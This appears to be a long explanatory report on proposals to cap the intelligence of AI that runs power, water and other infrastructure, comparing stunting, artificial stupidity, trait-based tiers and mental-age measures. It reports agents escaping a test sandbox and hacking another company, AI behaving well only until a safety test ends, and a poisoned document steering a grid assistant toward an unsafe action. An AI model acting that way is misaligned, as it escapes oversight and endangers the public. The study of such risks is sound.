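# Capping the intelligence of AI that runs infrastructure

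## What is being proposed, and what does AI do in infrastructure today?

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, transport, communications and health care. Their operators use artificial intelligence (AI) to monitor equipment, advise staff and sometimes control machinery. Infrastructure AI means any AI system used in one of these ways.

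Some people want to limit the intelligence of AI that runs infrastructure. In its simplest form, their proposal is that AI running an essential service should be no cleverer than a child and should not be sentient, meaning it should have no experiences that feel good or bad. The limit on cleverness is a capability ceiling, a rule that an AI system must not be able to do more than a stated amount. Engineers are more used to writing floors, which state the least a system must be able to do.

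The proposal responds to a worry, which some officials now take seriously, that AI running essential machinery could get out of control. In September 2026 the New York State Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, ordered them to report on their use of AI. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reported that concerns around the order included misconfigured models, made-up information, uncontrollable AI and attacks on key infrastructure. A child-level limit is presumably a response to the fear of uncontrollable AI, on the reasoning that a machine no smarter than a small child could not outwit the adults in a control room. The ban on sentience seems to rest on a similar hunch, that a machine without feelings would not want anything for itself.

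Nobody appears to have worked out the child-level version on paper, so the description above is partly inferred. The idea circulates as an informal suggestion with no named author, no stated age for the child and no list of tasks on which to compare child and machine. *Raise a child, not a god* (2025), a newspaper column in the Manila Bulletin, uses similar wording but does not argue for a cap. It revives the computing pioneer Alan Turing's idea of "child machines", modest systems that learn from experience and guidance as children do, and argues that they should develop beyond that starting point.

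Another informal proposal, CleanTechnica's *A Better Way To Look At AI Safety* (2025), goes further and suggests banning AI from control of power generation, gas lines and water treatment altogether. It borrows from disaster planning the idea that a hazard does damage only if it meets something vulnerable, so a landslide in an empty valley is not a disaster. On this view, society can keep rogue AI away from these systems without first settling how intelligent the AI is. More developed designs for limited AI exist, but they were meant for AI in general.

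### Where AI sits in a plant

How much a cap would change depends on the kind of AI now used in infrastructure. Engineers use the term "operational technology" for the computers and devices that monitor and move physical equipment, to distinguish them from office computing. They commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue Model, which sorts its devices and networks into levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the business offices at the top. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity bodies, matched AI uses to these levels in guidance they wrote with agencies from five other countries.

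Level 0 consists of the field devices: the pump, the valves, and the sensors that measure pressure and vibration. AI is connected to this level mainly through the sensor readings, which engineers use to train models that run at higher levels.

Level 1 consists of local controllers, small computers that each regulate one process, for instance by starting a pump when a tank runs low. Most of this control is fixed logic, with no learning. Some modern controllers also run a lightweight model, trained beforehand, that spots odd readings, balances loads or helps keep equipment in a known safe state.

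Level 2 contains the supervisory systems, the software and screens that staff use to watch the process and send it commands. A model at this level might detect unusual vibration in the pump and alert the operator before the pump breaks.

Level 3 covers the whole site. It includes the historian, a database of past readings that models use to predict when equipment will need maintenance. Some systems at this level also recommend actions to operators. The guidance gives a hypothetical example in which a company wants 30 days' warning of a generator failure and can tolerate very few false alarms. If the model is wrong, the company may replace a part too early.

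Large language models are mostly used on Levels 4 and 5, the office and business networks. These AI models are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and drive agents, which are programs that take actions as well as give answers. Companies use them to improve business processes, analyse data exported from the plant, and look for signs of intruders.

Small predictive models do most of the AI work near the machinery, while large language models are used mostly for paperwork. A typical predictive model takes a set of readings and returns a number, such as the chance that a bearing will fail this month. It may beat an experienced engineer at that one job, but it cannot follow a story or name the animals in a picture book, so most people would not call it cleverer than a child. A rule capping AI at a child's level would therefore mainly affect the language models.

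However, AI used for analysis and advice is not always separate from the systems that control equipment. The training organisation SANS, in its notice for *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), describes AI systems "now connected to the control systems themselves". It lists the risk from cloud-connected AI with write-back access, which lets the AI send changes to the controls as well as read from them. AI that cannot send commands can still affect operations through the advice it gives. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical case in which a grid operator uses an AI assistant to diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with a document that the assistant consults, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired employee under time pressure carries it out.

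Direct control by a language model is a further step. According to a February 2026 commentary on the industry site Energy Central, few utilities are likely to let an AI agent decide when to open or close a circuit breaker, because nobody can audit the model or be certain what it will do.

### How much of it there is

The available figures show wide use of AI by infrastructure companies but give little information about how much AI controls infrastructure. In the European Union, 34% of electricity and utility companies used at least one AI technology in 2025, compared with 20% of companies overall, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. In transport and storage, the share was generally below 12%. These figures count any use of AI, so a water company that drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that uses a model to adjust its pumps.

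In a more detailed US survey from April 2026, the consultancy Deloitte questioned executives of 60 investor-owned utilities. All the utilities were piloting or deploying traditional AI, according to T&D World's *Deloitte*, while 68% were doing so with generative AI, which produces text or images, and 38% with agentic AI. The most mature uses were inspecting equipment, monitoring its condition, catching faults early and managing outages. "Piloting or deploying" is a broad category that includes both a trial on one laptop and a system that a whole control room relies on.

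*Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (Nozomi Networks, 2026) reports on an industrial cybersecurity survey by Takepoint Research. Only 5.0% of respondents had agentic AI in production for protecting operational technology, and another 16.2% were running a pilot or proof of concept. Only 11.9% had drawn up and checked a formal account of which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or keeping the site running. Nozomi sells security products for such sites and helped pay for the survey, so it has an interest in the gap looking wide. Even so, 11.9% is low for such a basic precaution.

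None of this gives a count of the AI systems that can move a valve or open a breaker without a person's approval, which would be the most useful number to have before setting a ceiling. Governments do not seem to have one either. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*, a project with the British government's AI Security Institute, starts from the problem of "limited visibility" of where and how operators deploy AI. In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and the state's consumer counsel petitioned the utility regulator for a review. Tong said that the state's utilities were certainly using AI but that the extent was not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). The New York order requires reports twice a year, with the first due about mid-November 2026. Officials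 quoted by WXXI News called it one of the first efforts of its kind in the country.

The companies themselves may not know much more. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites one expert who said most utilities would be unable to retrace what information an AI system used, what it did or why.

### Intelligence, generality, autonomy, authority and sentience

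People who object to "intelligent" machines in a power station may mean any of several properties. *Close the gates* (2023), an essay against building superhuman general-purpose AI, objects to neural networks that outperform nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks. That objection combines intelligence (how well a system performs) with generality (how many kinds of task it covers). For infrastructure, it helps to consider autonomy and authority as well, and the second half of the proposal makes it necessary to consider sentience.

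Intelligence is the hardest of these to define. A workable meaning is how well a system performs tasks that take thought when a person does them. A protein-folding model is highly intelligent in this sense, because it predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, a problem that occupied biologists for decades. But there is no agreed definition, and Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* recalls that the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70, no two of them quite alike. The essay argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. It criticises the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner for ranking successive OpenAI models by school age, with GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a smart high schooler. A child-level ceiling would depend on a similar ranking being valid.

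Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. The protein-folding model has almost none, while an ordinary chatbot can plan a dinner, translate a recipe and help with a tax return.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each step, and it is different from intelligence. A robotic lawn mower has a lot of autonomy but little intelligence. It leaves its dock, cuts the grass and goes back to charge while its owner is at work.

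Authority is what a system is permitted and physically able to change, whatever its intelligence. The software of a self-driving car has authority over the steering and the brakes. The same software running in a simulator is just as intelligent but has no authority over a real car. In a telecommunications example from Tsipursky's *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys*, a company might let a network-management agent read measurements and recommend changes, but require a person's approval before it reroutes traffic or resets passwords. The informal rules in Energy Central's *AI and critical infrastructure* are stricter. They allow a model only to advise, and it may not decide by default when a person takes too long. Decisions that a substation needs within milliseconds would stay with relays, the simple protective devices that make them today.

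Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A dog that steps on a thorn feels pain, but hardly anyone thinks a robotic mower does when it bumps into a stone and backs away. Sentience does not simply rise with skill at tasks like long division, which a pocket calculator can do and a dog cannot. The two halves of the proposal therefore need separate arguments.

### Two meanings of "runaway"

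"Runaway AI" is also two ideas under one name, and the New York concerns included both of them.

In runaway automation, a system keeps doing harm faster than people can stop it, without any plan to escape their control. Wam Voster, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, warned of this in Briefly's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own*, saying that the next great infrastructure failure might begin with a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal. Suppose a technician updates a program that balances load on a grid and misplaces a decimal point, so that the program reads demand as ten times its true level and disconnects customers to compensate. The sudden drop in load disturbs the grid nearby, other automatic equipment reacts, and a large area could be dark before anyone in the control room understands the first alarm. Thapa and colleagues point out that AI can create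 new routes for such cascades. Two utilities with no cable between them may still run the same model or the same software, a link that a map of their physical connections would not show.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues goals its operators do not want and they can no longer correct or stop it. This requires abilities that a load-balancing program lacks, such as recognising a safety test and behaving well until it ends. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, that AI behaviour that undermines human control is already a major challenge for safety testing. They treat such behaviour as an early warning of loss of control.

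Tsipursky supports the warning by citing OpenAI's disclosure that its systems had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The independent evaluator METR later reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found and used a shared message board, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. The incident didn't involve any power or water systems, but Tsipursky argues that a similar failure affecting a grid or a communications network could be far more severe.

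A cap on intelligence is clearly relevant to loss of control, because breaking out of a test environment takes skill. Its relevance to runaway automation is much less clear, because the program with the misplaced decimal was already less intelligent than any child.

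## Who has proposed holding AI at or below human level?

Several philosophers and computer scientists have designed AI that stays at or below some level of ability, and OpenAI added a proposal in November 2026. Nearly all of them were considering AI in general, usually a future system that could do most of what a person can, and none set out to design a controller for a power station. Their reasoning still matters for infrastructure because a child-level rule would run into many of the same difficulties, but some of it applies poorly there.

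### Stunting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the best-known early version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about how people could keep control of an AI much cleverer than themselves. Developers can try to give the AI goals that suit people, or they can limit what it can do, which Bostrom calls capability control. One form of capability control is stunting. John Danaher explains in a summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that stunting means hampering the AI directly, for example by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or restricting the data it can process.

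Bostrom thought that stunting faced a dilemma, because an AI held back too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one held back too little can overcome its handicaps. A reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 13*, describes the danger as an AI that keeps improving itself until its makers lose control of it. There may be a level in between that is both safe and useful, but Bostrom expected it to be hard to hit.

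He was no more confident about limiting the AI's information. If developers showed it only facts about peptides, which are short chains of the molecules that make up proteins, those facts might still bear on other subjects in ways the developers had not noticed, and a strong enough reasoner could work out much more from first principles. However, this worry depends on the reasoner being very strong. A model that predicts pump failures from vibration readings will not deduce unrelated facts from them, such as the existence of the stock market.

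The dilemma is also weaker inside a plant than it is for someone who hoped for an artificial scientist, because most controllers near the machinery are already "dumb software" and do their jobs well. It is still a problem for the language models that advise staff. They are useful because they can make sense of an unfamiliar fault report, and an assistant too limited to mislead anyone might also be too limited to do that.

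Bostrom also described a way to enforce a limit, which he called a tripwire. Developers would test the AI regularly and shut it down if it came close to a set level of ability or improved suspiciously fast. A child-level rule would need something similar, since suppliers update their software after they install it. Bostrom expected that an advanced AI might find a way around the tests, and that developers might lose patience with a tripwire that kept halting their project.

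*Superintelligence 13* also objects that stunting only gains time, because it does nothing to stop someone less careful from building an unstunted superintelligence. This makes stunting much like slowing down AI research. It concedes that this view may be too pessimistic, since a well-controlled AI could help people reach a safer position. The objection hardly matters to a water company, which wants its pumps to run and isn't competing to build the most powerful AI.

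Readers of the guide tried to fill in the details. One proposed a list of taboo subjects, including computers, chip design and programming languages, and a separate system that would block anything on the list before the AI could learn it. The reader thought this would make a safe and capable service robot. Another replied that understanding structure may be part of general intelligence, so an AI that had never seen code might still build a stronger version of itself in its own memory. Modern substations are also full of computers, so an AI that knew nothing about computers would be little help there.

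### Only as much intelligence as the job needs

*Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a 2015 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed limiting an AI's intelligence from the start, rather than building a superintelligence and then struggling to restrain it. Developers can do this by giving the AI a slower processor or a smaller neural network. The post acknowledged that nobody knows how much computing power a task needs, or how far above human level an AI can be before it becomes dangerous. One answer is to start with very little computing power and add more until the AI solves the problem.

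The author preferred to make the AI limit its own effort. In the post's example, someone asks for a plan to collect 10,080 paperclips. One AI draws up plans, and another, which only makes predictions, estimates each plan's chance of success. Without the proposed rule, the planner might keep going until it was 99.99% sure of success, even rewriting its own code or inventing exotic machinery. Under the rule, it scores best by finding a plan with a 90% chance of success in as little computing time as possible, and then it stops. The task needs a clear end point, so "collect as many paperclips as possible" would not work.

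The author admitted that the planner would still exploit any loophole in the task, and worried that it might hand over a copy of its own code with the penalty removed. One commenter thought that the predicting AI would try to take over the world's computers to make its predictions more accurate. Another doubted that human-level AI could exist, since a machine of middling power would beat people at some tasks and lose to them at others. A third asked why a plan that is quick to find should be safe. The author replied that a weaker mind could have found such a plan, and that weaker minds are less dangerous.

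That reply is not very reassuring for electricity. Suppose an operator asks for a plan to restore power to a town after a storm. The quickest plan to find is probably to close every breaker at once. A better plan reconnects the town district by district, because fridges and heaters that have been off for hours all start together and can overload the lines. It also includes a check that no repair crew is touching a cable. These precautions take extra computing time, so the penalty discourages them. A 90% chance of success is also too low for a job that has to go right after every storm.

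### Artificial stupidity

Trazzi and Yampolskiy's *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on a human-level limit. They want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks, to be no more capable than an average person. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its designers have deliberately limited it to match a person's ability.

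The stupidity in Trazzi and Yampolskiy's early examples is mostly pretended. Video game designers make enemies miss their first shot so that the player has time to react. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges in a contest that it was human, partly by posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English, which made judges more forgiving of its mistakes. Goostman was a weak program, but a strong one could also imitate a child, so childish behaviour doesn't prove that a program has only a child's abilities. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want to limit what their AGI can actually do, starting with its hardware.

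They begin by estimating the brain's capacity. It has about 100 billion neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, for a total of 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. If each stores one bit, the brain holds at most about 10¹⁵ bits, or 125,000 gigabytes. They concede that this figure is rough, because neuroscientists do not know exactly how synapses store information and some may hold more than one bit. For speed, they use Bostrom's estimate of at most 10¹⁷ operations a second. They also estimate that 125,000 gigabytes of disk space would cost at most $50,000 at 2017 prices, so expense alone would not keep an AI below human level.

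They advise allowing an AI far less storage than a brain has. They consider anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe, because the compressed text of the English Wikipedia took up about 12 gigabytes, and an AI that stored all of it would have a great advantage over any person. They would prefer something nearer ten million bits (a little over one megabyte), a figure they take from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence.

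The next step is to slow the AI down. People can hold only about seven things in mind at once, so the AI's short-term memory would contain just two or three pointers to items in its long-term memory, and it would retrieve information more slowly than a person does. It would also pause before responding to a complex image, because the brain takes up to 100 milliseconds to process one.

The AI's decisions would follow Hick's law, a finding from psychology about how long people take to choose. Choosing among *n* equally likely options takes a time of *a* + *b* log₂ *n*, where *a* and *b* are constants, so each doubling of the options adds the same delay, *b*. Choosing among 16 circuit breakers would take *b* longer than choosing among eight. In a control room, the AI would be slowest when the most alarms were sounding. Even the short pause for images would be far too long for a substation's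 relays.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that slow hardware is not enough. The brain may not use the best possible methods, so a machine with better ones could outthink a person while doing fewer operations per second. They therefore add limits in software. To keep the AI from rewriting its own code, its designers could forbid this outright or encrypt the code to make it harder. The designers would also stop the AI from deleting its activity logs, so that supervisors could see what it had done.

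An AI that cannot change its own code might still persuade a person to do it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy answer that an AI of human intelligence would not be persuasive enough. This is hard to accept, since fraudsters of ordinary intelligence often persuade employees to reveal their passwords, and even small children can change adults' minds.

The design includes 14 human biases that designers would build in on purpose. An AI with courtesy bias would try not to offend anyone. One with functional fixedness, the habit of seeing only the usual use for an object, would not think of hacking. Trazzi and Yampolskiy give each bias about a sentence and report no experiments, but it is easy to imagine how two of them might affect an AI that runs a power grid.

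Trazzi and Yampolskiy expect the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, to stop an AI from successfully planning a takeover. But the bias would also make an AI worse at running a grid, which requires planning all day. If the AI allows one hour to start a gas plant that needs three, the plant will be late for the evening peak and some customers may lose power. The bias may not even help against a takeover, because an AI that underestimates the obstacles might be more willing to try, and a failed attempt to seize a grid could still do a lot of damage.

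There is a better case for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. It would have helped with the misplaced decimal point, because the controller would have been less likely to disconnect customers over one strange reading. When a line really is overloaded, though, the controller has to move or cut demand before the line fails and overloads its neighbours. A controller that waited because of the bias would let the blackout spread. The bias does not help the controller tell a false alarm from a real one. Trazzi and Yampolskiy themselves warn that some of the biases can lead to irrational behaviour and that designers should add them with caution.

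They also concede four limitations:

- The design assumes that developers will build AGI by imitating the brain with neural networks, and that this approach will succeed before any other.
- Preventing an AI from improving itself may be very difficult, and may even conflict with keeping it open to correction by people.
- It may be impossible for an AI to work under such heavy restrictions and still be generally intelligent.
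- The design offers no way to build a safe superintelligence.

Running a waterworks doesn't require superintelligence, so the lack of it is harmless here. The doubt about heavy restrictions is more serious. It repeats Bostrom's dilemma, which the numbers have not resolved. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also argue that fully describing human limits would be as hard as building human-level AI itself.

### Limiting a combination of traits

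Other proposals reject "human level" as the limit. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an expanded version of *Close the gates*, Aguirre points out that people differ so much at any mental task that there is no single human level to match. Intelligence also has many dimensions, and a machine can be far ahead of people on one and behind them on another.

Aguirre, a physicist, argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. People have all three, which is why they are so much more effective than ordinary software, and a machine with all three could replace them or escape their control. A system that lacks one or two of them is easier to manage. The examples in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, include a bot that bids in auctions, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, which is brilliant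 at the board game Go but can do nothing else. Aguirre calls such controllable systems "Tool AI", but adds that tools, such as chainsaws, are not automatically safe.

He defines how much of each trait counts as strong. A strongly autonomous system can carry out multi-step tasks or complex real-world actions with little oversight. A strongly general one can handle and learn tasks it wasn't trained for, and a strongly intelligent one matches human experts at what it does best. By these definitions, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was strong only in generality.

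Aguirre proposes that governments regulate AI according to how many of these traits are strong. At the higher tiers, developers would have to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of major harm is acceptably low. The last column of this table adds hypothetical examples from infrastructure.

| Tier | Strong traits | What the developer must do | Possible example |
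|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | A basic model that flags odd pump readings |
| 1 | One | Perhaps get a safety case approved before use, depending on the risk | A model that predicts bearing failures as well as an expert |
| 2 | Two | Register before training, then pass independent audits and get a safety case approved | A system that balances a regional grid by itself at expert level |
| 3 | All three | Get approval before training, guarantee a limit on the risk and include a permanent off switch | An agent that could run the whole utility |
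| 4 | Any model above a set amount of computing | Wait for an international agreement to lift the ban | None likely |

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit Aguirre is affiliated with, proposed tiers based on the same three traits for an international AI summit that February. It argued that products that could do more harm should meet higher standards, and that nuclear reactors, for example, should not be tested in the same category as sandwiches.

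Aguirre's scheme suits infrastructure better than a child-level rule in one respect, because it allows a narrow model that predicts bearing failures better than any engineer. But it sorts systems mainly by how hard they would be to control and barely covers their authority. The program with the misplaced decimal point is strong in autonomy at most, so it would fall in tier 1 alongside much less dangerous software. It would get closer attention only through the scheme's allowance for risk and use. Aguirre suggests in a footnote that some especially risky uses belong in a higher tier, but his example is an AI expert in virology.

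Aguirre's main doubt is whether the traits can stay separate. He writes that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily make autonomous. For example, a utility might install a clever assistant that only answers questions, and a year later a contractor might connect it to software that lets it act on its answers. Aguirre suggests training models that are poor at planning, or that avoid questions about what to do.

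Aguirre also notes that driving looks like a narrow task, yet a self-driving car needs broad knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road. Running a grid may be similar. A model trained only on voltages lacks the knowledge to recognize a danger that is obvious to a person, such as a child's kite tangled in a power line. Aguirre's answer to whether people could manage powerful AI tools at all is "a clear...maybe".

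The Singapore Consensus, the 2026 statement of research priorities, adopts the same three traits and proposes research on limiting each. Researchers can limit autonomy by confining an agent to a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do little harm. They can limit generality with machine unlearning, which suppresses a model's abilities in a chosen subject, such as biological weapons. To limit intelligence, the Consensus proposes "intelligence-bounded systems", whose ability matches the difficulty and danger of the job.

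The argument for bounding intelligence is only a few sentences long. Its main evidence is that people often use chatbots for simple tasks, such as looking up facts, summarising text and brainstorming, that do not need the most advanced AI. The Consensus adds that requests that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. These are good reasons not to use more AI than a job needs, and a smaller model is usually cheaper too. But the habits of chatbot users are weak evidence of how much intelligence it takes to run a reservoir. The passage also gives no method for bounding intelligence, although it cites a good deal of research on sandboxes and unlearning.

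One example in the Consensus counts against a child-level rule. It describes a future self-driving car that drives better than any person. The car would have high autonomy and intelligence, but its risk of loss of control would be negligible because it could only drive. A child-level rule for transport would ban that car and leave the driving to less capable drivers.

### Ceilings above human level

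OpenAI's proposal would put the ceiling much higher. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

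Eight days later the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they reasoned that even an AI designed to do what people want could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable.

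Pachocki, Altman and Brockman would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means, roughly, that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. OpenAI describes perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. A company can calculate a model's perplexity, but not whether the model is "as clever as a child". Perplexity would be no use for most AI near the machinery, though, because models that do jobs such as predicting bearing failures don't predict text. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want common limits. It says that pausing the training of its most capable models in September hurt its competitive position.

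In August 2026 the SAFE AI Foundation, an American organisation, proposed a maximum safe level for AI, which it calls the SAFE AI Operating Point. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), written for the foundation, describes it as an upper bound on capability and autonomy, beyond which people cannot keep effective control. The paper expresses the rule as *C* ≤ *C*max, where *C* is a system's capability and *C*max is the most that anyone should build or use. It gives no value for *C*max and no unit for *C*, so a utility could not use the formula to check whether a system is within the limit.

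Toh and Jain are more specific about who should have access to AI below the limit. They divide AI into three tiers. AI for learning is deliberately limited and open to everyone. AI for exploration, meaning research and development, comes with more checks as its capability rises. Frontier AI, the most capable kind, is only for vetted organisations that keep full records of its use. Toh and Jain list critical infrastructure as a use for frontier AI, along with defence, aviation and finance.

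Toh and Jain score each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record, then assign it a tier based on its highest score. Even a simple pump controller could be in the top tier because of what it controls, and its operator would then have to keep records and be accountable for its use. The child-level proposal would keep the most capable AI away from essential services, whereas Toh and Jain would let power companies use it under supervision and give the deliberately limited AI to students.

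## What would "child-level" mean for a machine?

Limiting a machine to a child's level requires a way to tell what level it has reached. Psychologists have described children by age level for more than a century, and the proposal seems to borrow that practice. The practice works fairly well for children, for reasons that mostly do not apply to machines.

### Where mental age comes from

In 1904 the French Ministry of Education set up a commission to decide what to do about schoolchildren with learning difficulties. Alfred Binet, a psychologist on the commission, and his colleague Théodore Simon devised a series of short tasks that an examiner could give to any child. They published the first version in 1905, and in 1908 they grouped the tasks by the age at which most children could do them. Three-year-olds could usually point to their nose and repeat two digits, for example, and seven-year-olds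 could copy a diamond. A child who managed the tasks for seven-year-olds but not those for eight-year-olds had a mental age of seven, whatever the child's real age.

The German psychologist William Stern later suggested dividing mental age by actual age, because being two years behind is more serious at four than at twelve. A ten-year-old who performs like a typical eight-year-old scores 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. Other psychologists multiplied the result by 100, which gives an intelligence quotient, or IQ, of 80. Modern tests instead compare people with others of the same age and set the average at 100, so a seven-year-old and a forty-year-old can both have an IQ of 100 without being equally capable.

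Neither kind of IQ makes sense for a machine. A model with a mental age of seven that finished training six months ago would have an IQ of 1,400 by Stern's formula. The modern version compares a person's score with the scores of people the same age, and a model has no such age group. A child-level rule would therefore have to use mental age itself.

Mental age is useful because it lets people guess a lot from one number. A teacher who hears that a pupil has a mental age of seven can guess roughly which sums the pupil can do, how long a story they can follow and how many instructions to give at once. These guesses are often right because nearly all mental abilities improve together between the ages of four and twelve, and schools teach most subjects in a similar order.

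Abilities are also correlated among people of the same age. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. A single common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's scores, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). That leaves plenty of room for exceptions, such as a gifted six-year-old who may do arithmetic at a ten-year-old's level but still have tantrums typical of their age.

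### Why machines do not have a mental age

A pocket calculator can hold eight digits without a mistake, which many adults cannot do. On Binet's scale, it would pass the digit tasks at every age and fail the rest, such as pointing to the nose or copying a diamond. Its skill with digits doesn't help anyone guess what else it can do, because its designers built it for one job.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people can't do these things either. Any ordinary computer can do both, so an AI would need some deliberate limits, or "artificial stupidity", to match a person. Yampolskiy also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared computers to a flood rising over a landscape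 of human abilities, covering lowlands such as arithmetic before peaks such as hand-eye coordination. Children develop these abilities in a very different order, and most can catch a ball before they can do long division.

Like children, however, language models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had results on all five core tests, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. With each test weighted equally, a single common factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. That is a much stronger pattern than psychologists find in people.

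Some of that strength comes from mixing old and new models. Krakauer points out that the early models were bad at everything and the late ones were good at everything. A psychologist who tested four-year-olds and twelve-year-olds together would get a similar effect. Models also learn from much the same text, and companies tune them to do well on well-known tests. Across four tests, the common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when companies began to sell models that reason step by step. The first figure is based on eight models and the second on four, so the drop may be partly chance.

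Even a perfect correlation between abilities would show only that the model best at algebra is also best at programming. To have a mental age of seven, a model would need a seven-year-old's grasp of stories, shapes and other people as well as a seven-year-old's arithmetic. Every model in Krakauer's sample could be far better than children at sums and far worse at mazes, and the correlations would be the same. The sample also contained only language models, so it provides no evidence about whether a pump controller's abilities are correlated.

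Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, looked at the abilities one by one. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results and which underlies most modern intelligence tests. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, each with narrower ones inside it. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10 points, so that a well-educated adult would score 100 in total. They then scored two OpenAI models:

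| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Recalling what it knows, accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed at simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

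GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics, which included calculus, and zero for storing new memories. No healthy child has this profile. A seven-year-old cannot do calculus but can remember the next day that a stove was hot. OpenAI has since released stronger models, whose profiles surely differ, but a higher total score would not necessarily make a model's profile more like a child's.

*A Definition of AGI* adapts tests designed for people, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that nobody has shown that such items measure the same thing in a machine. When a child repeats a string of digits, the examiner learns something about the child's attention, but a computer can store the string in a file. In an earlier study, some models scored 42.9% on a college-level test with illustrated questions, even though they couldn't see the illustrations. A student with that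 score would probably have looked at the pictures, whereas the models may have picked up clues from the wording or remembered similar questions.

The total also depends on how the ten abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted them equally to reward breadth, which is reasonable for their purpose, but some of what they count, such as a sense of rhythm under hearing, is of little use to a water company.

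### Models and children on the same tasks

Direct comparisons between models and children avoid some of these problems, since both get the same tasks. In a well-known early comparison, the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested language models on false-belief stories. In a typical story, someone puts an object in one place, another person secretly moves it, and the question is where the first person will look for it. Kosinski gave 11 models 40 such tasks and counted one as solved only if the model also got seven variations of the story right. The mid-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-olds in earlier studies. Kosinski did not test children himself, and the result concerned one ability in models that are now long out of date. It also doesn't mean that GPT-4 had a mental age of six, since the same model could write computer programs.

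*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models and children on pictures instead of stories. It used 388 visual puzzles of 22 types that need very little language. Some involve following a line through a tangle, counting stacked blocks when some are hidden, or finding two identical shapes among many similar ones. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1% on the full set. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, with all three on their highest reasoning settings.

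The children took a shorter version, with 20 puzzles to finish in a 45-minute lesson. There were 80 of them, 20 each at ages three, six, ten and twelve. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives approximate averages for most of the age groups and several models, all on the short version:

| Who took the short test | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12% |
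| GPT-5.2 | 20% |
| Three-year-olds | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 45% |
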